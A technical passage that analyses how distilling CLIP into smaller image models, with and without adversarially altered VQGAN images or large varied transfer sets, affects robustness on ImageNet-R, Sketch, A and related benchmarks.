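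The teacher was CLIP ViT-L/14. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts a picture into square patches and processes them as a sequence. The L stands for "large" (about 300 million parameters in the image encoder), and 14 is the patch width in pixels. The main students were ViT-B/16 (ViT-B below), a smaller transformer with about 86 million parameters, and ResNet-50, with about 25 million.

### Distillation on the original images

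Plain distillation raised ViT-B's accuracy on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys and other renditions, from 39.5% to 51.5%. The teacher scores 87.7%, so distillation closed about 25% of the gap between them. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs, the student's accuracy fell from 19.0% to 16.0%.

ViT-B's clean accuracy fell too. A less accurate model would normally do worse on ImageNet-R's renditions, so all 12 points of the gain there count as effective robustness. The lower clean accuracy may explain some of the loss on ImageNet-A, where scores depend steeply on clean accuracy.

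The result for ResNet-34, a smaller convolutional network, is much harder to interpret. Distillation raised its clean accuracy by eight points, which would improve its scores on most shifted test sets even if its effective robustness stayed the same. Much of that rise may be due to a weak baseline. Zhou and colleagues' undistilled ResNet-34 scored 66.5% on ImageNet, while the PyTorch library's pretrained ResNet-34 scores 73.3% after a simple training recipe. The distilled model is only about one point more accurate than PyTorch's.

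A smaller concern is that Zhou and colleagues probably did not retrain the undistilled ViT-B baseline. Its scores match, after rounding, those Mao, Chen and colleagues (2022) had published a year earlier in *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training*. If the distilled student was trained with a somewhat different recipe, the recipe could explain some of the difference in scores. It is unlikely to account for the 12 points on ImageNet-R, but it could account for the three on ImageNet-A.

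The teacher's clean accuracy is also hard to reconcile with other reported figures for CLIP. Zhou and colleagues list it as 79.9%, but Radford and colleagues reached only 76.2% with their best zero-shot model. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) gives 75% for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 without fine-tuning and 85% with it. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the ImageNet-R accuracy of the mid-sized CLIP discussed earlier by 12 points, so the teacher, which scores 87.7% there, is probably close to the zero-shot model. The shares of the gap on ImageNet-R do not depend on whether the teacher was fine-tuned.

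It is perhaps surprising that the student learned anything about renditions. One possible reason is that ImageNet's training set contains some. If they make up 0.4% of it, the transfer set included about 5,000, each with CLIP's probabilities attached. Another possible reason is that CLIP's soft targets on ordinary photographs penalise a student that relies on texture alone. Plain distillation on all of ImageNet can't separate these explanations, but repeating it without the renditions would.

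It is less surprising that three-quarters of the gap remained, because CLIP's own accuracy depends on how similar a test image is to images in its training data. In the 2023 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, CLIP correctly classified about 35% of the sketches that had no similar image in its training set, and up to 69% of those with a near-duplicate. The images in ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch generally have much closer neighbours in LAION than in ImageNet. Their later study showed that CLIP loses much of its advantage on renditions when it trains only on photographs, and the student trains almost entirely on photographs.

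### Adversarial training with realistic images

DAD builds on a method for training a single network without a teacher, which Mao and colleagues call discrete adversarial training (DAT). Ordinary adversarial training looks for a small change δ to the pixels of each training image that makes the network's loss as large as possible, and then trains the network on the changed image:

min over θ of E [ max over δ of CE(y, f_θ(x + δ)) ], with the size of δ below a fixed limit

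Here f_θ is the network with weights θ, and y is the label. Adversarial training usually makes a network harder to attack but lowers its clean accuracy. Mao and colleagues argue that accuracy falls because the altered images contain faint pixel noise that no camera or artist would produce, so the network trains on inputs that occur only in attacks. But adversarial training can improve the ordinary accuracy of language models. They suggest this is because text consists of discrete symbols, so an adversarial sentence is often one that a person could have typed by mistake.

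To get something similar for pictures, they use a VQGAN, a network that compresses an image into a grid of entries from a fixed vocabulary and then redraws it. An encoder turns the image into a grid of vectors, one for each small region. The VQGAN replaces each vector v with the nearest entry in a learned list, the codebook z₁ to z_K:

v_q = the zₖ for which ‖v − zₖ‖ is smallest

A decoder then generates an image from the replaced vectors. The encoder, codebook and decoder are trained to reproduce the original image as closely as possible. Q(x) below denotes the image produced by the whole process.

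In a codebook with two entries, at 0 and 1 on a line, a region that the encoder places at 0.30 becomes 0. If a perturbation moves it to 0.40, it still becomes 0, and the perturbation disappears from the redrawn image. A region at 0.45 also becomes 0, but the same perturbation moves it to 0.55, so the VQGAN draws it with the other entry. A perturbation therefore either has no effect on a region or replaces it with a different piece of plausible image. The change can be much larger than the perturbation, but it should look less like noise.

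DAT replaces x + δ in the loss with Q(x + δ) and drops the limit on δ. Finding a good δ requires the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which raises a technical problem. Choosing the nearest codebook entry is a jump, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and gives no direction to follow. The usual workaround is to pretend that the replacement did nothing and copy the gradient straight through it. Mao and colleagues go a step further. Since Q(x) looks almost the same as x, they copy the gradient across the entire VQGAN, because sending it back through the encoder and decoder would more than triple the memory and computation. Each training step then works as follows:

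1. Redraw the image with the VQGAN to get Q(x).
2. Compute the gradient of the network's loss with respect to Q(x), and multiply it by 0.1 to get δ.
3. Add δ to the original image and redraw the sum, which gives Q(x + δ).
4. Train the network on Q(x + δ) with the original label.

Mao and colleagues applied this to several ImageNet models. For ImageNet-C, the column shows the mean corruption error, where lower is better.

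| Model | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | A | Stylized | C (mCE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 63.2 | 36.2 | 24.1 | 0.0 | 7.4 | 76.7 |
| ResNet-50 with DAT | 76.5 | 65.0 | 41.9 | 27.3 | 4.4 | 10.8 | 74.2 |
| ViT-B | 79.9 | 67.9 | 39.5 | 29.2 | 19.0 | 16.6 | 54.5 |
| ViT-B with DAT | 81.5 | 70.8 | 47.3 | 34.8 | 30.2 | 23.1 | 44.7 |

Every score improved, including clean accuracy. These models had no teacher, so DAD's gain over the undistilled student shows a benefit from CLIP only if it is larger than the gain from altered images without CLIP.

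### How DAD uses the teacher

DAD changes which network the perturbation is designed to trouble. In DAT it is the network in training. In DAD it is CLIP. For each training image, the method takes these steps:

1. Find a perturbation δ of the image that raises CLIP's loss on the correct label.
2. Pass the perturbed image through the VQGAN to get x′ = Q(x + δ).
3. Keep x′ only if CLIP still classifies it correctly.
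4. Train the student to match CLIP's probabilities on x′ as well as on the original image.

Leaving out the temperature, and writing λ₁ and λ₂ for the weights of the terms, the objective for one image is

L = CE(y, f(x)) + λ₁ · KL( t(x) ‖ f(x) ) + λ₂ · m(x′) · KL( t(x′) ‖ f(x′) )

where t and f are the teacher's and student's probabilities, and m(x′) is 1 if the teacher's most probable class for x′ is y and 0 otherwise. With the last term removed, this is plain distillation.

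The filter m matters because CLIP has little adversarial robustness. An attack on an image's pixels can make CLIP confidently wrong, and a student trained to match it on that image would learn the mistake. On the images that pass the filter, CLIP is still right but less certain than before the attack. This lower certainty also makes its soft targets more informative.

Using a fixed teacher also saves computation. In DAT, the network changes at every step, so the altered images must be regenerated. In DAD, x′ depends only on CLIP and the VQGAN, which are both fixed, so the same altered image can be reused throughout training and for any number of students. Zhou and colleagues describe the overhead as minor compared with similar techniques. However, the images are not adapted to what the student has yet to learn. *Improving Knowledge Distillation Under Unknown Covariate Shift Through Confidence-Guided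 Data Augmentation* (2025) instead uses confidence to guide generation towards images the student is unsure about.

### Why the teacher's gradient might help

The linear example from the discussion of transfer sets gives a reason to perturb images against the teacher. The teacher had weights w_T = (2, 0) for shape and texture, so it used only shape. Every transfer input was a multiple of (1, 1), and the student ended with weights (1, 1), relying equally on both cues.

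For a linear classifier, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is

∇ₓ CE = ( σ(w·x) − y ) · w

which is always a multiple of the weights of the classifier under attack. Raising the teacher's loss on the input (1, 1), with label 1, therefore means reducing the shape cue and leaving texture alone. This might give (0.5, 1). The teacher's score drops from 2 to 1 and its probability from 0.88 to 0.73, so it is still right and the input passes the filter. A student that matches the teacher on both inputs has to satisfy w₁ + w₂ = 2 and 0.5w₁ + w₂ = 1, and the only solution is (2, 0), the teacher's own weights.

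The same thing happens in any number of dimensions. The original input and its perturbed copy differ by a multiple of w_T, so adding the copy brings w_T into the span of the transfer inputs. A student that starts from zero then recovers the teacher exactly. Perturbing against the student does not help in the two-dimensional example, because the student's weights are a multiple of (1, 1). Its perturbations are too, so the altered inputs lie on the same line as the originals.

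The example also suggests that the altered inputs and the teacher's probabilities work best together, because a texture-only classifier gets both labels right and only the teacher's drop in confidence rules it out.

In a deep network, the gradient differs for each image, so a single perturbed photograph shows only how the teacher behaves near that photograph. Much of CLIP's gradient also points towards pixel noise that exploits the model's weaknesses. The VQGAN may filter out some of this noise, but it can also remove useful parts of the perturbation. The linear case therefore shows how DAD could work, but experiments are needed to test whether it does work that way.

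### Separating the images from the teacher

Zhou and colleagues trained ViT-B with and without each ingredient. The scores on ImageNet-R are:

| ViT-B, ImageNet-R accuracy, % | Original images only | With DAD images |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels | 39.5 | 51.7 |
| Distilled from CLIP | 51.5 | 65.1 |

Distillation with adversarial images closes 25.6 of the 48.2 points between the student and the teacher, or 53%, about twice the share that plain distillation closes. Mao and colleagues applied DAT to a ViT-Huge, which has about seven times as many parameters as ViT-B. That model scored 87.0% on ImageNet but only 65.6% on ImageNet-R, almost the same as the distilled ViT-B.

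Distillation alone adds 12.0 points and the adversarial images alone add 12.2. If the two effects added up, the combination would score 63.7%, but it scores 1.4 points higher. Each therefore helps at least as much when the other is present, which suggests that the student learns different things from them. Based on the linear example, however, we would expect a larger bonus from combining them. The 1.4-point surplus is small enough that it could be due to chance, so these figures give little support to the idea that the teacher's probabilities are especially informative on adversarial images.

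The student in the top right cell of the table (51.7%) trained on labels, but it still relied on CLIP, which supplied the gradients that shaped its images and then filtered them. DAT is closer to a version without CLIP, and the same architecture trained with DAT scored 47.3%. The 4.4-point difference may come from CLIP's gradients and filter, but it may also reflect other differences between the two training runs, which separate groups carried out.

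On ImageNet-A, distillation seems to hurt accuracy and adversarial images seem to help. Plain distillation lowered ViT-B's score from 19.0% to 16.0%, while DAT raised it to 30.2% without a teacher. Any improvement that a DAD student makes on this dataset should therefore be credited mainly to its adversarial images. This fits the content of ImageNet-A, which consists of natural photographs of known objects in confusing settings. Classifying them depends less on knowledge of unfamiliar styles and more on resistance to misleading cues, which a model practices when its training images are repeatedly made harder.

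A student can also improve considerably on ImageNet-Sketch without CLIP. DAT raised ViT-B's accuracy from 29.2% to 34.8%. *Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness* (2021) reports a larger gain from a simpler change, which was to train and test a ViT on only VQGAN codebook entries instead of pixels. Accuracy rose from 28.6% to 39.1% on sketches and from 38.2% to 48.8% on ImageNet-R, while clean accuracy stayed at 78.7%. The codebook preserves an object's overall structure but discards fine detail, so the network can't rely on fine texture as much. Accuracy fell from 16.9% to 14.8% on ImageNet-A, where that detail may be needed.

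Zhou and colleagues tested whether the VQGAN alone could explain DAD's success. Using VQGAN reconstructions of unperturbed images gave 49.3% on ImageNet-R. They also tried images from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, with a generic prompt, and got 45.9%. Both scores are better than the undistilled student's 39.5%, but lower than the 51.5% that plain distillation reaches with no generated images, and far below DAD's 65.1%.

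The Stable Diffusion result is the more interesting of the two because that model learned from LAION's web images and can draw in almost any style. The experiment shows that extra pictures from a powerful generator are not enough when the prompt is generic, but it doesn't show whether prompts for paintings, toys and cartoons would help.

### Smaller gains for ResNet-50

ResNet-50 benefited less than ViT-B. It scored 36.2% on ImageNet-R without distillation and 51.6% with DAD. This gain of 15.4 points closed 30% of the gap to the teacher, while ViT-B gained 25.6 points and closed 53%.

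The comparison with methods that use no teacher is also less favourable for ResNet-50. Mao and colleagues combined DAT with DeepAugment, which distorts images by passing them through randomly modified image-processing networks, and AugMix, which blends several simple transformations of the same picture. Their ResNet-50 reached 47.9% on ImageNet-R, so altering images without using CLIP can achieve 11.7 points of DAD's 15.4-point gain, or about three-quarters. For ViT-B, DAT alone achieves 7.8 of the 25.6 points, or less than a third. Adding DeepAugment and AugMix might close some of the remaining 17.8-point gap with DAD.

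| ImageNet-R accuracy, % | Undistilled | Altered images, no CLIP | DAD | Share of gap closed by DAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 39.5 | 47.3 (DAT) | 65.1 | 53% |
| ResNet-50 | 36.2 | 47.9 (DAT, DeepAugment, AugMix) | 51.6 | 30% |

The results do not show why the two students differ. ResNet-50 has less than a third of ViT-B's parameters, so it may lack the capacity to match CLIP on both photographs and altered images. It is also a convolutional network, while the teacher and ViT-B are both transformers, and a student may match its teacher more closely when their architectures are similar. Distilling the same teacher into a transformer of ResNet-50's size would help to separate the effects of size and architecture, as would measuring how closely each student matched CLIP on its own transfer set.

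### A weakness the student inherits

CLIP has a higher error on the corrupted photographs of ImageNet-C than the undistilled ViT-B, whose mean corruption error (mCE) is 54.5. A student that copied CLIP perfectly would therefore get worse at handling corrupted images, and the DAD student inherits some of this weakness.

Training on altered images without CLIP works much better on this test. DAT lowered ViT-B's mCE from 54.5 to 44.7, and combining it with DeepAugment and AugMix lowered ResNet-50's from 76.7 to 50.8. Distilling from CLIP on ImageNet is probably the wrong choice for someone who mainly expects noisy or blurred photographs, even though it helps with paintings. Zhou and colleagues note that DAD combines easily with other ways of altering images. A student trained with such a combination might get some of both benefits, but its loss would still train it to agree with CLIP where CLIP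 is weak.

The loss used to measure agreement between student and teacher can also affect robustness somewhat. *CLIP-RD* (2026) trains small CLIP-style students to copy relations between the teacher's embeddings. They scored 1.1 to 2.0 points higher on variants of ImageNet than students trained with CLIP-KD, an earlier method of distilling CLIP, and had lower error across ImageNet-C's corruption categories. Both sets of students learned from CLIP, so the comparison does not show that either avoids the teacher's weakness. The gains are much smaller than the 13.6 points that DAD images added to plain distillation on ImageNet-R, though the students and training data are too different for a direct comparison.

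### The Wasserstein bound

Zhou and colleagues support the method with a theoretical framework for distilling from a robust teacher with added images. The framework uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two distributions of images are. The distance W(A, Q) is the smallest average distance between paired images, over all ways of pairing each image from distribution A with one from distribution Q.

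In the notation used here, the reasoning behind a bound of this kind starts with the disagreement between teacher and student on an image x:

d(x) = ½ Σₖ | tₖ(x) − fₖ(x) |

This is 0 when their probabilities are equal and 1 when they have no class in common. The student's probability for the correct class can fall short of the teacher's by at most d(x). If R_Q(f) is the average probability that the student gives to wrong classes on a test distribution Q, and R_Q(t) is the same for the teacher, then

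R_Q(f) ≤ R_Q(t) + E_Q[d]

The disagreement on test images, E_Q[d], is unknown, but it is possible to relate it to the disagreement on the transfer set. Suppose d changes by at most K for each unit of distance between two images. (K is called a Lipschitz constant.) If x comes from the transfer distribution A and z is its partner from Q, then d(z) ≤ d(x) + K‖x − z‖. Averaging over all pairs gives E_Q[d] ≤ E_A[d] + K·W(A, Q), and therefore

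R_Q(f) ≤ R_Q(t) + E_A[d] + K · W(A, Q)

The student's error under shift is at most the teacher's error under shift, plus the two models' disagreement on the transfer set, plus a penalty for the distance between the transfer set and the test images.

The first term is a good reason to choose a robust teacher. It is low for CLIP on paintings and higher on corrupted photographs, which is consistent with CLIP's students doing well on the former and badly on the latter. Adding images can increase the second term, because students have more trouble matching the teacher on varied transfer images, as Stanton and colleagues found on CIFAR-100.

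For real networks, the third term is probably too large for the bound to be useful. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours consists of 150,528 numbers, each of which can be scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Changing each by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, moves the picture a distance of about 1.5. If an attack of this size switches CLIP from certainty in the right class to certainty in a wrong one, while the student's answer stays the same, then d goes from 0 to 1, and K must be at least 0.66. If photographs and the sketches they are paired with differ by an average of 0.2 per number, the distance between them is at least 78. The third term is then more than 50, but d can never exceed 1 anyway.

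The inequality also holds for any transfer set, whether the added images come from DAD, a VQGAN without perturbation, or Stable Diffusion. Explaining DAD's advantage would require showing that its images lower the right-hand side more than the others do, for instance by being closer to paintings. Even that would only lower the upper bound on the student's error, not necessarily the error itself.

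What Mao and colleagues measured makes it doubtful that such images are much closer to paintings. They compared their altered images with the originals over 1,000 batches, using the averages and variances that a ResNet-50 records in its last normalisation layer. For DAT images, the correlation with the originals peaked at about 0.95, higher than for ordinary adversarial images. They take this as the reason that DAT does not harm clean accuracy. But if P is the distribution of the original photographs, the triangle inequality gives

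W(A, Q) ≥ W(P, Q) − W(P, A)

so images that stay close to the photographs can't be much closer to the paintings than the photographs are. The measurement is only a rough guide to W(P, A), because it used a network's internal statistics and DAT's images, which are not the same as DAD's. Still, the linear example offers a more plausible account of the gain on ImageNet-R. There, a single altered input close to the original was enough to make the student agree with the teacher on every other input, because the alteration showed which cue the teacher used. A bound that depends on the distance between transfer and test images cannot capture that effect.

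## Distillation on tens of millions of varied images

A student distilled on ImageNet learns CLIP's outputs almost only for photographs, and altering those photographs adds few new kinds of image. The alternative is a much larger and more varied transfer set. *DIME-FM* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used 40 million public images to distil the same teacher, CLIP ViT-L/14, into a ViT-B/32. This student is a transformer with patches 32 pixels wide, and it needs about one-eighteenth of the teacher's computation per image.

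The images came from three sources. About 15 million were web images from Conceptual Captions, two datasets (CC3M and CC12M) that pair images with the text published with them. Another 14 million were Flickr images from YFCC. The rest came from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection of labelled images than the standard ImageNet benchmark, with that benchmark's 1,000 classes removed.

### Matching similarities to sentences

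Sun and colleagues wanted a general-purpose student that could classify zero-shot, as CLIP does. Such a model has no fixed list of classes, so they used sentences instead. The student keeps the teacher's text encoder and learns only a new image encoder. Let uᵢ and ûᵢ be the teacher's and student's embeddings of image i, and vⱼ the embedding of sentence j. (To keep the formulas simple, assume that the student also keeps the teacher's final projection of the text.) The two models' similarities are

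sᵢⱼ = cos(uᵢ, vⱼ) and ŝᵢⱼ = cos(ûᵢ, vⱼ)

and the main loss is

L = Σᵢ KL( softmaxⱼ(100 sᵢⱼ) ‖ softmaxⱼ(100 ŝᵢⱼ) ) + Σⱼ KL( softmaxᵢ(100 sᵢⱼ) ‖ softmaxᵢ(100 ŝᵢⱼ) )

The softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities, as in zero-shot classification. The first sum treats the sentences in a batch as classes and compares the two models' probabilities for each image. The second treats the images as classes and compares the probabilities for each sentence. The loss doesn't depend on which sentence belongs to which image, so the student can be trained without captioned images. Loading each image together with its own caption didn't help in a small test (38.3% on ImageNet, against 39.0% without pairing).

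Each sentence checks the student's embedding in one direction. If the first sum is zero, ŝᵢⱼ − sᵢⱼ must be the same for every sentence j. For embeddings of length one, this means that

(ûᵢ − uᵢ) · (vⱼ − vₖ) = 0 for every pair of sentences j and k

If the differences between sentence embeddings span the whole space, the only solution is ûᵢ = uᵢ. Enough sentences can therefore determine the student's embedding of every transfer image, but they don't directly constrain its embeddings of other images.

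In practice the loss never reaches zero, and the choice of sentences affects which errors it penalizes most. With three million images from Conceptual Captions, the student scored 39.0% on ImageNet when the text consisted of the images' captions, and 33.2% when it consisted of random sentences from books, news and web pages. Sun and colleagues therefore searched 1.58 billion such sentences for ones that describe something visible. For each image, they took the sentence whose embedding the teacher placed closest to the image's. When several images had the same closest sentence, one image kept it and the others went through another round of matching with the remaining sentences. The search stopped once a round matched few of the images left. With three million sentences chosen this way, the student scored 39.2%, slightly higher than with the captions.

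Sun and colleagues also used a pseudo-text loss, which replaces the text embedding vⱼ with uⱼ, the teacher's embedding of another image, so the student has to match cos(uᵢ, uⱼ) with cos(ûᵢ, uⱼ). With captions as the text, giving this loss 30% of the weight raised ImageNet accuracy from 64.2% to 64.8% and average accuracy under shift from 48.1% to 49.4%. Using it alone worked much worse. They attribute this to CLIP's image and text embeddings occupying separate regions of the space, so a student can match the teacher on images and still be inaccurate in the directions that class texts use.

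### Comparison with a CLIP model of the same size

The best student used 28.4 million selected sentences. Sun and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's own ViT-B/32, which trained on 400 million image-text pairs.

| Accuracy, % | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | A | ObjectNet | Average under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 63.4 | 55.9 | 69.0 | 42.3 | 31.5 | 44.2 | 48.6 |
| Distilled ViT-B/32 | 66.5 | 58.9 | 69.8 | 46.5 | 32.2 | 43.2 | 50.2 |

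The student is 1.6 points better under shift, but 3.1 points better on ImageNet. Only its gain on sketches is larger than its gain on ImageNet, and it does slightly worse on ObjectNet. A more accurate CLIP model usually gains more than this under shift. In the scores given by Faghri, Vasu and colleagues (2025) in *MobileCLIP2*, OpenAI's ViT-B/16 is 5.0 points ahead of its ViT-B/32 on ImageNet and 7.4 points ahead on a similar average of shifted sets. By that rough standard, the distilled student has a little less effective robustness than OpenAI's models, but still far more than a classifier trained on ImageNet. The ordinary ResNet-50 discussed earlier scores about ten points higher than the student on ImageNet but only 36.2% on ImageNet-R.

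The difference in data is also smaller than 40 million versus 400 million, because the teacher learned from the 400 million pairs and the student uses the teacher's text encoder, which has about twice as many parameters as the one in OpenAI's ViT-B/32. The student also went through its images 100 times, so it processed about four billion images, roughly a third as many as OpenAI's model. The result is most useful to someone who can download CLIP but does not have its training data. With 40 million uncaptioned images, they can train a model of a different size or design that is about as robust as the one OpenAI would have trained.

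The result is much less impressive when the student is compared with its teacher. Sun and colleagues do not report the teacher's accuracy on the shifted sets, but Zhou and colleagues list 87.7% on ImageNet-R for CLIP ViT-L/14. The student is 17.9 points behind on ImageNet-R but only about nine points behind on ImageNet, taking 75% to 76% as the teacher's zero-shot accuracy there. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 is 18.7 points behind ViT-L/14 on ImageNet-R, so distillation recovered less than one point of the gap between OpenAI's small and large models.

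Calculating what share of the gap distillation closed would require training the same student on the same images without a teacher. Sun and colleagues made this comparison only with a different student, the small transformer Swin-Tiny, and did not report it on the shifted sets. With images from ImageNet-21K, distillation reached 59.5% on ImageNet, compared with 51.4% for ordinary contrastive training with the same frozen text encoder. After they added YFCC, distillation reached 60.0% and contrastive training 58.7%. Most of the teacher's advantage disappeared once the training set included 1.3 million images related to ImageNet's classes, although contrastive training needed captions to use them.

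### Size and variety of the image set

Sun and colleagues also varied the size of the image set and the text separately. When they fixed the text and varied the number of images, robustness followed the number of images more closely than it followed ImageNet accuracy. For example, distilling on ImageNet's own training pictures raised ImageNet accuracy without a reliable gain under distribution shift. When they fixed the images and varied the text, robustness rose and fell with ImageNet accuracy. The equation for the embeddings would lead us to expect this, because extra sentences only specify the teacher's output more fully on images the student already has.

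They conclude that distillation should use more images, but their experiment doesn't separate the number of images from their variety. The images came from different sources, and they didn't compare a mixed set with an equally large set from one source.

Results on individual tasks give some support to the importance of variety. The distilled student did clearly worse than OpenAI's ViT-B/32 on five of 21 datasets. Sun and colleagues attribute three of these results to a lack of related images in the transfer set, which had about 1,100 for handwritten digits, 579 for facial expressions and none for car models. On the other two, medical slides and distances in street scenes, the teacher itself does worse than ViT-B/32, so the student had a weaker model to learn from. However, the transfer set also had only 90 related images for aircraft and 610 for traffic signs, and the student did not do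 clearly worse on either.

*Recursive CLIP* (Mazurek, Presta and Byra, 2026) shows how much the image set can matter. With the same loss, its ViT-B/16 student scored 59.0% on ImageNet-R after distillation on CC3M and 81.6% after distillation on CC3M and CC12M together. Its accuracy also rose from 38.4% to 58.5% on sketches and by 24.8 points on ImageNet. Here too, both the number of images and their source changed.

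Stronger evidence for variety comes from models trained without a teacher. In *CLIP-RD*, an undistilled ViT-B/16 trained on 9.4 million pairs from Conceptual Captions scores 35.5% on ImageNet and 46.8% on ImageNet-R. The undistilled ViT-B in Zhou and colleagues' experiments scores about 80% on ImageNet and 39.5% on ImageNet-R. A larger training set could explain higher accuracy overall, but not why the model that is less accurate on ImageNet is better at recognising renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' experiments with equally large training sets also suggest that variety matters. A transfer set probably works the same way, since the student can learn the teacher's outputs on renditions directly only if the set includes renditions. A test of this would compare two transfer sets of equal size, one of photographs and one of mixed images, with the same teacher and text.

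### What to copy from the teacher

A student can also copy the teacher's embeddings directly, which is called feature matching. *CLIP-KD* (2023) compared this with several other losses, and its combination of feature matching, similarity matching and a contrastive term became a standard baseline. The contrastive term matches the student's image embeddings to the teacher's embeddings of the corresponding captions, and the student's text embeddings to the teacher's embeddings of the corresponding images.

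Mazurek and colleagues repeated parts of the comparison with a more accurate teacher, a ViT-B/16 trained on DFN-2B, a filtered collection of web images and captions. The student had the same architecture and trained on CC3M. They added each loss to CLIP's ordinary one:

| Added loss | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature matching | 37.0 | 31.7 | 46.3 | 27.9 |
| Similarity matching | 26.2 | 22.4 | 28.8 | 14.2 |
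| Contrastive term | 19.3 | 16.4 | 22.3 | 9.8 |
| Matching of intermediate layers | 31.0 | 26.5 | 47.5 | 23.9 |
| Features, similarities and contrastive term | 37.3 | 32.5 | 46.9 | 27.0 |
| Features at five times the weight, with similarities | 47.7 | 41.3 | 59.0 | 38.4 |

Each row comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or so may be due to chance. Feature matching accounts for nearly all of the standard combination's accuracy. The last row gives it five times the weight and drops the contrastive term, which together add more than ten points on ImageNet, ImageNet-R and sketches. Mazurek and colleagues made these changes one at a time in a smaller student, and the extra weight produced most of the gain. Accuracy was still rising at the highest weight they tried.

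The student trained to match the teacher's intermediate layers is six points less accurate on ImageNet than the one trained with the standard combination, yet it does slightly better on ImageNet-R. This could mean that matching the layers transfers some robustness that matching the final outputs misses. However, a student that reuses a single block of layers did not show the same effect, scoring only 17.0% on ImageNet-R with this loss.

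*CLIP-RD* offers a geometric argument for comparing the two models' embeddings directly. If R is a rotation applied to all of the student's embeddings, then

(Rû) · (Rv̂) = û · v̂

where v̂ is the student's embedding of a text. Matching similarities within each model therefore can't determine how the student's space lines up with the teacher's. *CLIP-RD* adds losses that compare each model's embeddings with the other's. But a rotated student would also make exactly the same zero-shot predictions, so this freedom alone can't be what makes similarity matching weaker. Another possible reason is that feature matching gives the student a complete target for each image, while in similarity matching most captions in a batch have probabilities near zero and contribute little. With the frozen text encoder in *DIME-FM*, the student cannot rotate its text embeddings freely, so the problem largely disappears.

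*CLIP-RD* outperformed *CLIP-KD* by 1.8 points on ImageNet and by a similar margin on the shifted sets, so the gain looks like a general improvement in accuracy, with little sign of extra effective robustness.

### How much of the gap compact students close

Both 2026 studies include undistilled students trained on the same captioned images, so the share of the gap closed can be calculated. The teacher is a ViT-L/14 in the first row of the table and a ViT-B/16 in the next three, both trained on 400 million pairs from LAION. In the last three rows, the teacher is the DFN-trained ViT-B/16.

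| Student | Image-encoder parameters, millions | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | Points behind teacher on R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CLIP-RD*, ViT-B/16 | 86 | 58% | 53% | 66% | 58% | 12.9 |
| *CLIP-RD*, ResNet-50 | 38 | 63% | 59% | 66% | 64% | 11.0 |
| *CLIP-RD*, ResNet-18 | 11 | 28% | 25% | 26% | 24% | 31.7 |
| *CLIP-RD*, ViT-T/16 | 6 | 34% | 33% | 32% | 29% | 29.6 |
| Mazurek and colleagues, ViT-B/16 | 86 | 90% | 89% | 96% | 90% | 1.5 |
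| Mazurek and colleagues, six blocks | 44 | 81% | 79% | 84% | 80% | 5.9 |
| Mazurek and colleagues, one block | 8 | 55% | 51% | 56% | 52% | 20.5 |

These shares are larger than the 25% that plain distillation on ImageNet closed for ViT-B on ImageNet-R, but the two are not directly comparable. The undistilled students here trained on only 9 to 14 million pairs and scored below 40% on ImageNet, so they had a lot of room to improve everywhere. In every row, the share closed on ImageNet is close to the share closed under shift. Distillation made these students better at recognising objects in general, and their robustness improved along with that. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the gain on renditions was all effective robustness. Absolute scores are easier to compare. Zhou and colleagues' best ViT-B reached 65.1% on ImageNet-R, against 71.8% for the ViT-B/16 in *CLIP-RD* and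 81.6% for the one trained by Mazurek and colleagues.

Student size makes a big difference. With the same teacher and images, a ResNet-50 closes about two-thirds of the gap on ImageNet-R, while ResNet-18 and ViT-T/16 close a third or less. The two smallest students also have smaller text encoders. The ResNet-50 result bears on the earlier question of why that network gained less than ViT-B from distillation on ImageNet. A convolutional network can evidently learn much of a transformer teacher's ability to recognize renditions, at least with a more varied transfer set.

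The 96% in the table belongs to a student as large as its teacher, so it is evidence that distillation can work well, but not that compression can. The six-block and one-block students have fewer parameters because they reuse blocks of layers. The first runs each block twice, and the second runs its only block twelve times. Both need less memory than the full model but as much computation. That amount of computation may be why the one-block student closes twice as much of the gap as ResNet-18 does, although it also had a different teacher and a heavier weight on feature matching.

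### Students trained on billions of images

The most accurate compact models use far more data than this. *TinyCLIP* (2023) starts the student from a subset of a larger model's weights and trains it to match the teacher's image-text similarities. In Faghri and colleagues' comparison, a *TinyCLIP* model with 61 million parameters in its image encoder scores 62.4% on ImageNet and 48.7% on average under distribution shift. OpenAI's ViT-B/32, with 86 million, scores almost the same.

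In *Active Data Curation Effectively Distills Large-Scale Multimodal Models*, Udandarao, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2024) use a large model to choose the student's training examples. Let p(x) be the probability that the large model gives to the correct caption of image x, and q(x) the student's. If the chance of choosing a pair is proportional to p(x), the student's expected loss is proportional to

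−Σₓ p(x) log q(x)

This is the usual distillation loss with only the correct caption's term kept, so selecting data with a large model is itself a form of distillation. Udandarao and colleagues favour pairs on which the large model has a low loss and the student still has a high one, and keep one in five. Selection alone beat ordinary distillation on most of their 27 tests. It did worse on four, including cars and textures, possibly because the filter had discarded useful images. Their final method, ACED, therefore combines selection with distillation.

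They compare ACED with MobileCLIP, a family of distilled models designed for phones. Their largest model scores 76.9% on ImageNet and 70.7% under shift, against 74.4% and 68.1% for the MobileCLIP model that uses similar compute. The gains are almost equal, so most of the improvement under shift probably reflects higher accuracy. In the same comparison, a ResNet-50 from *CLIP-KD* scores 41.6% under shift, and OpenAI's ResNet-50, trained on 26 times as many examples, scores 44.6%. These averages are not comparable with Faghri and colleagues' figures, where the same MobileCLIP model scores 63.1% under shift.

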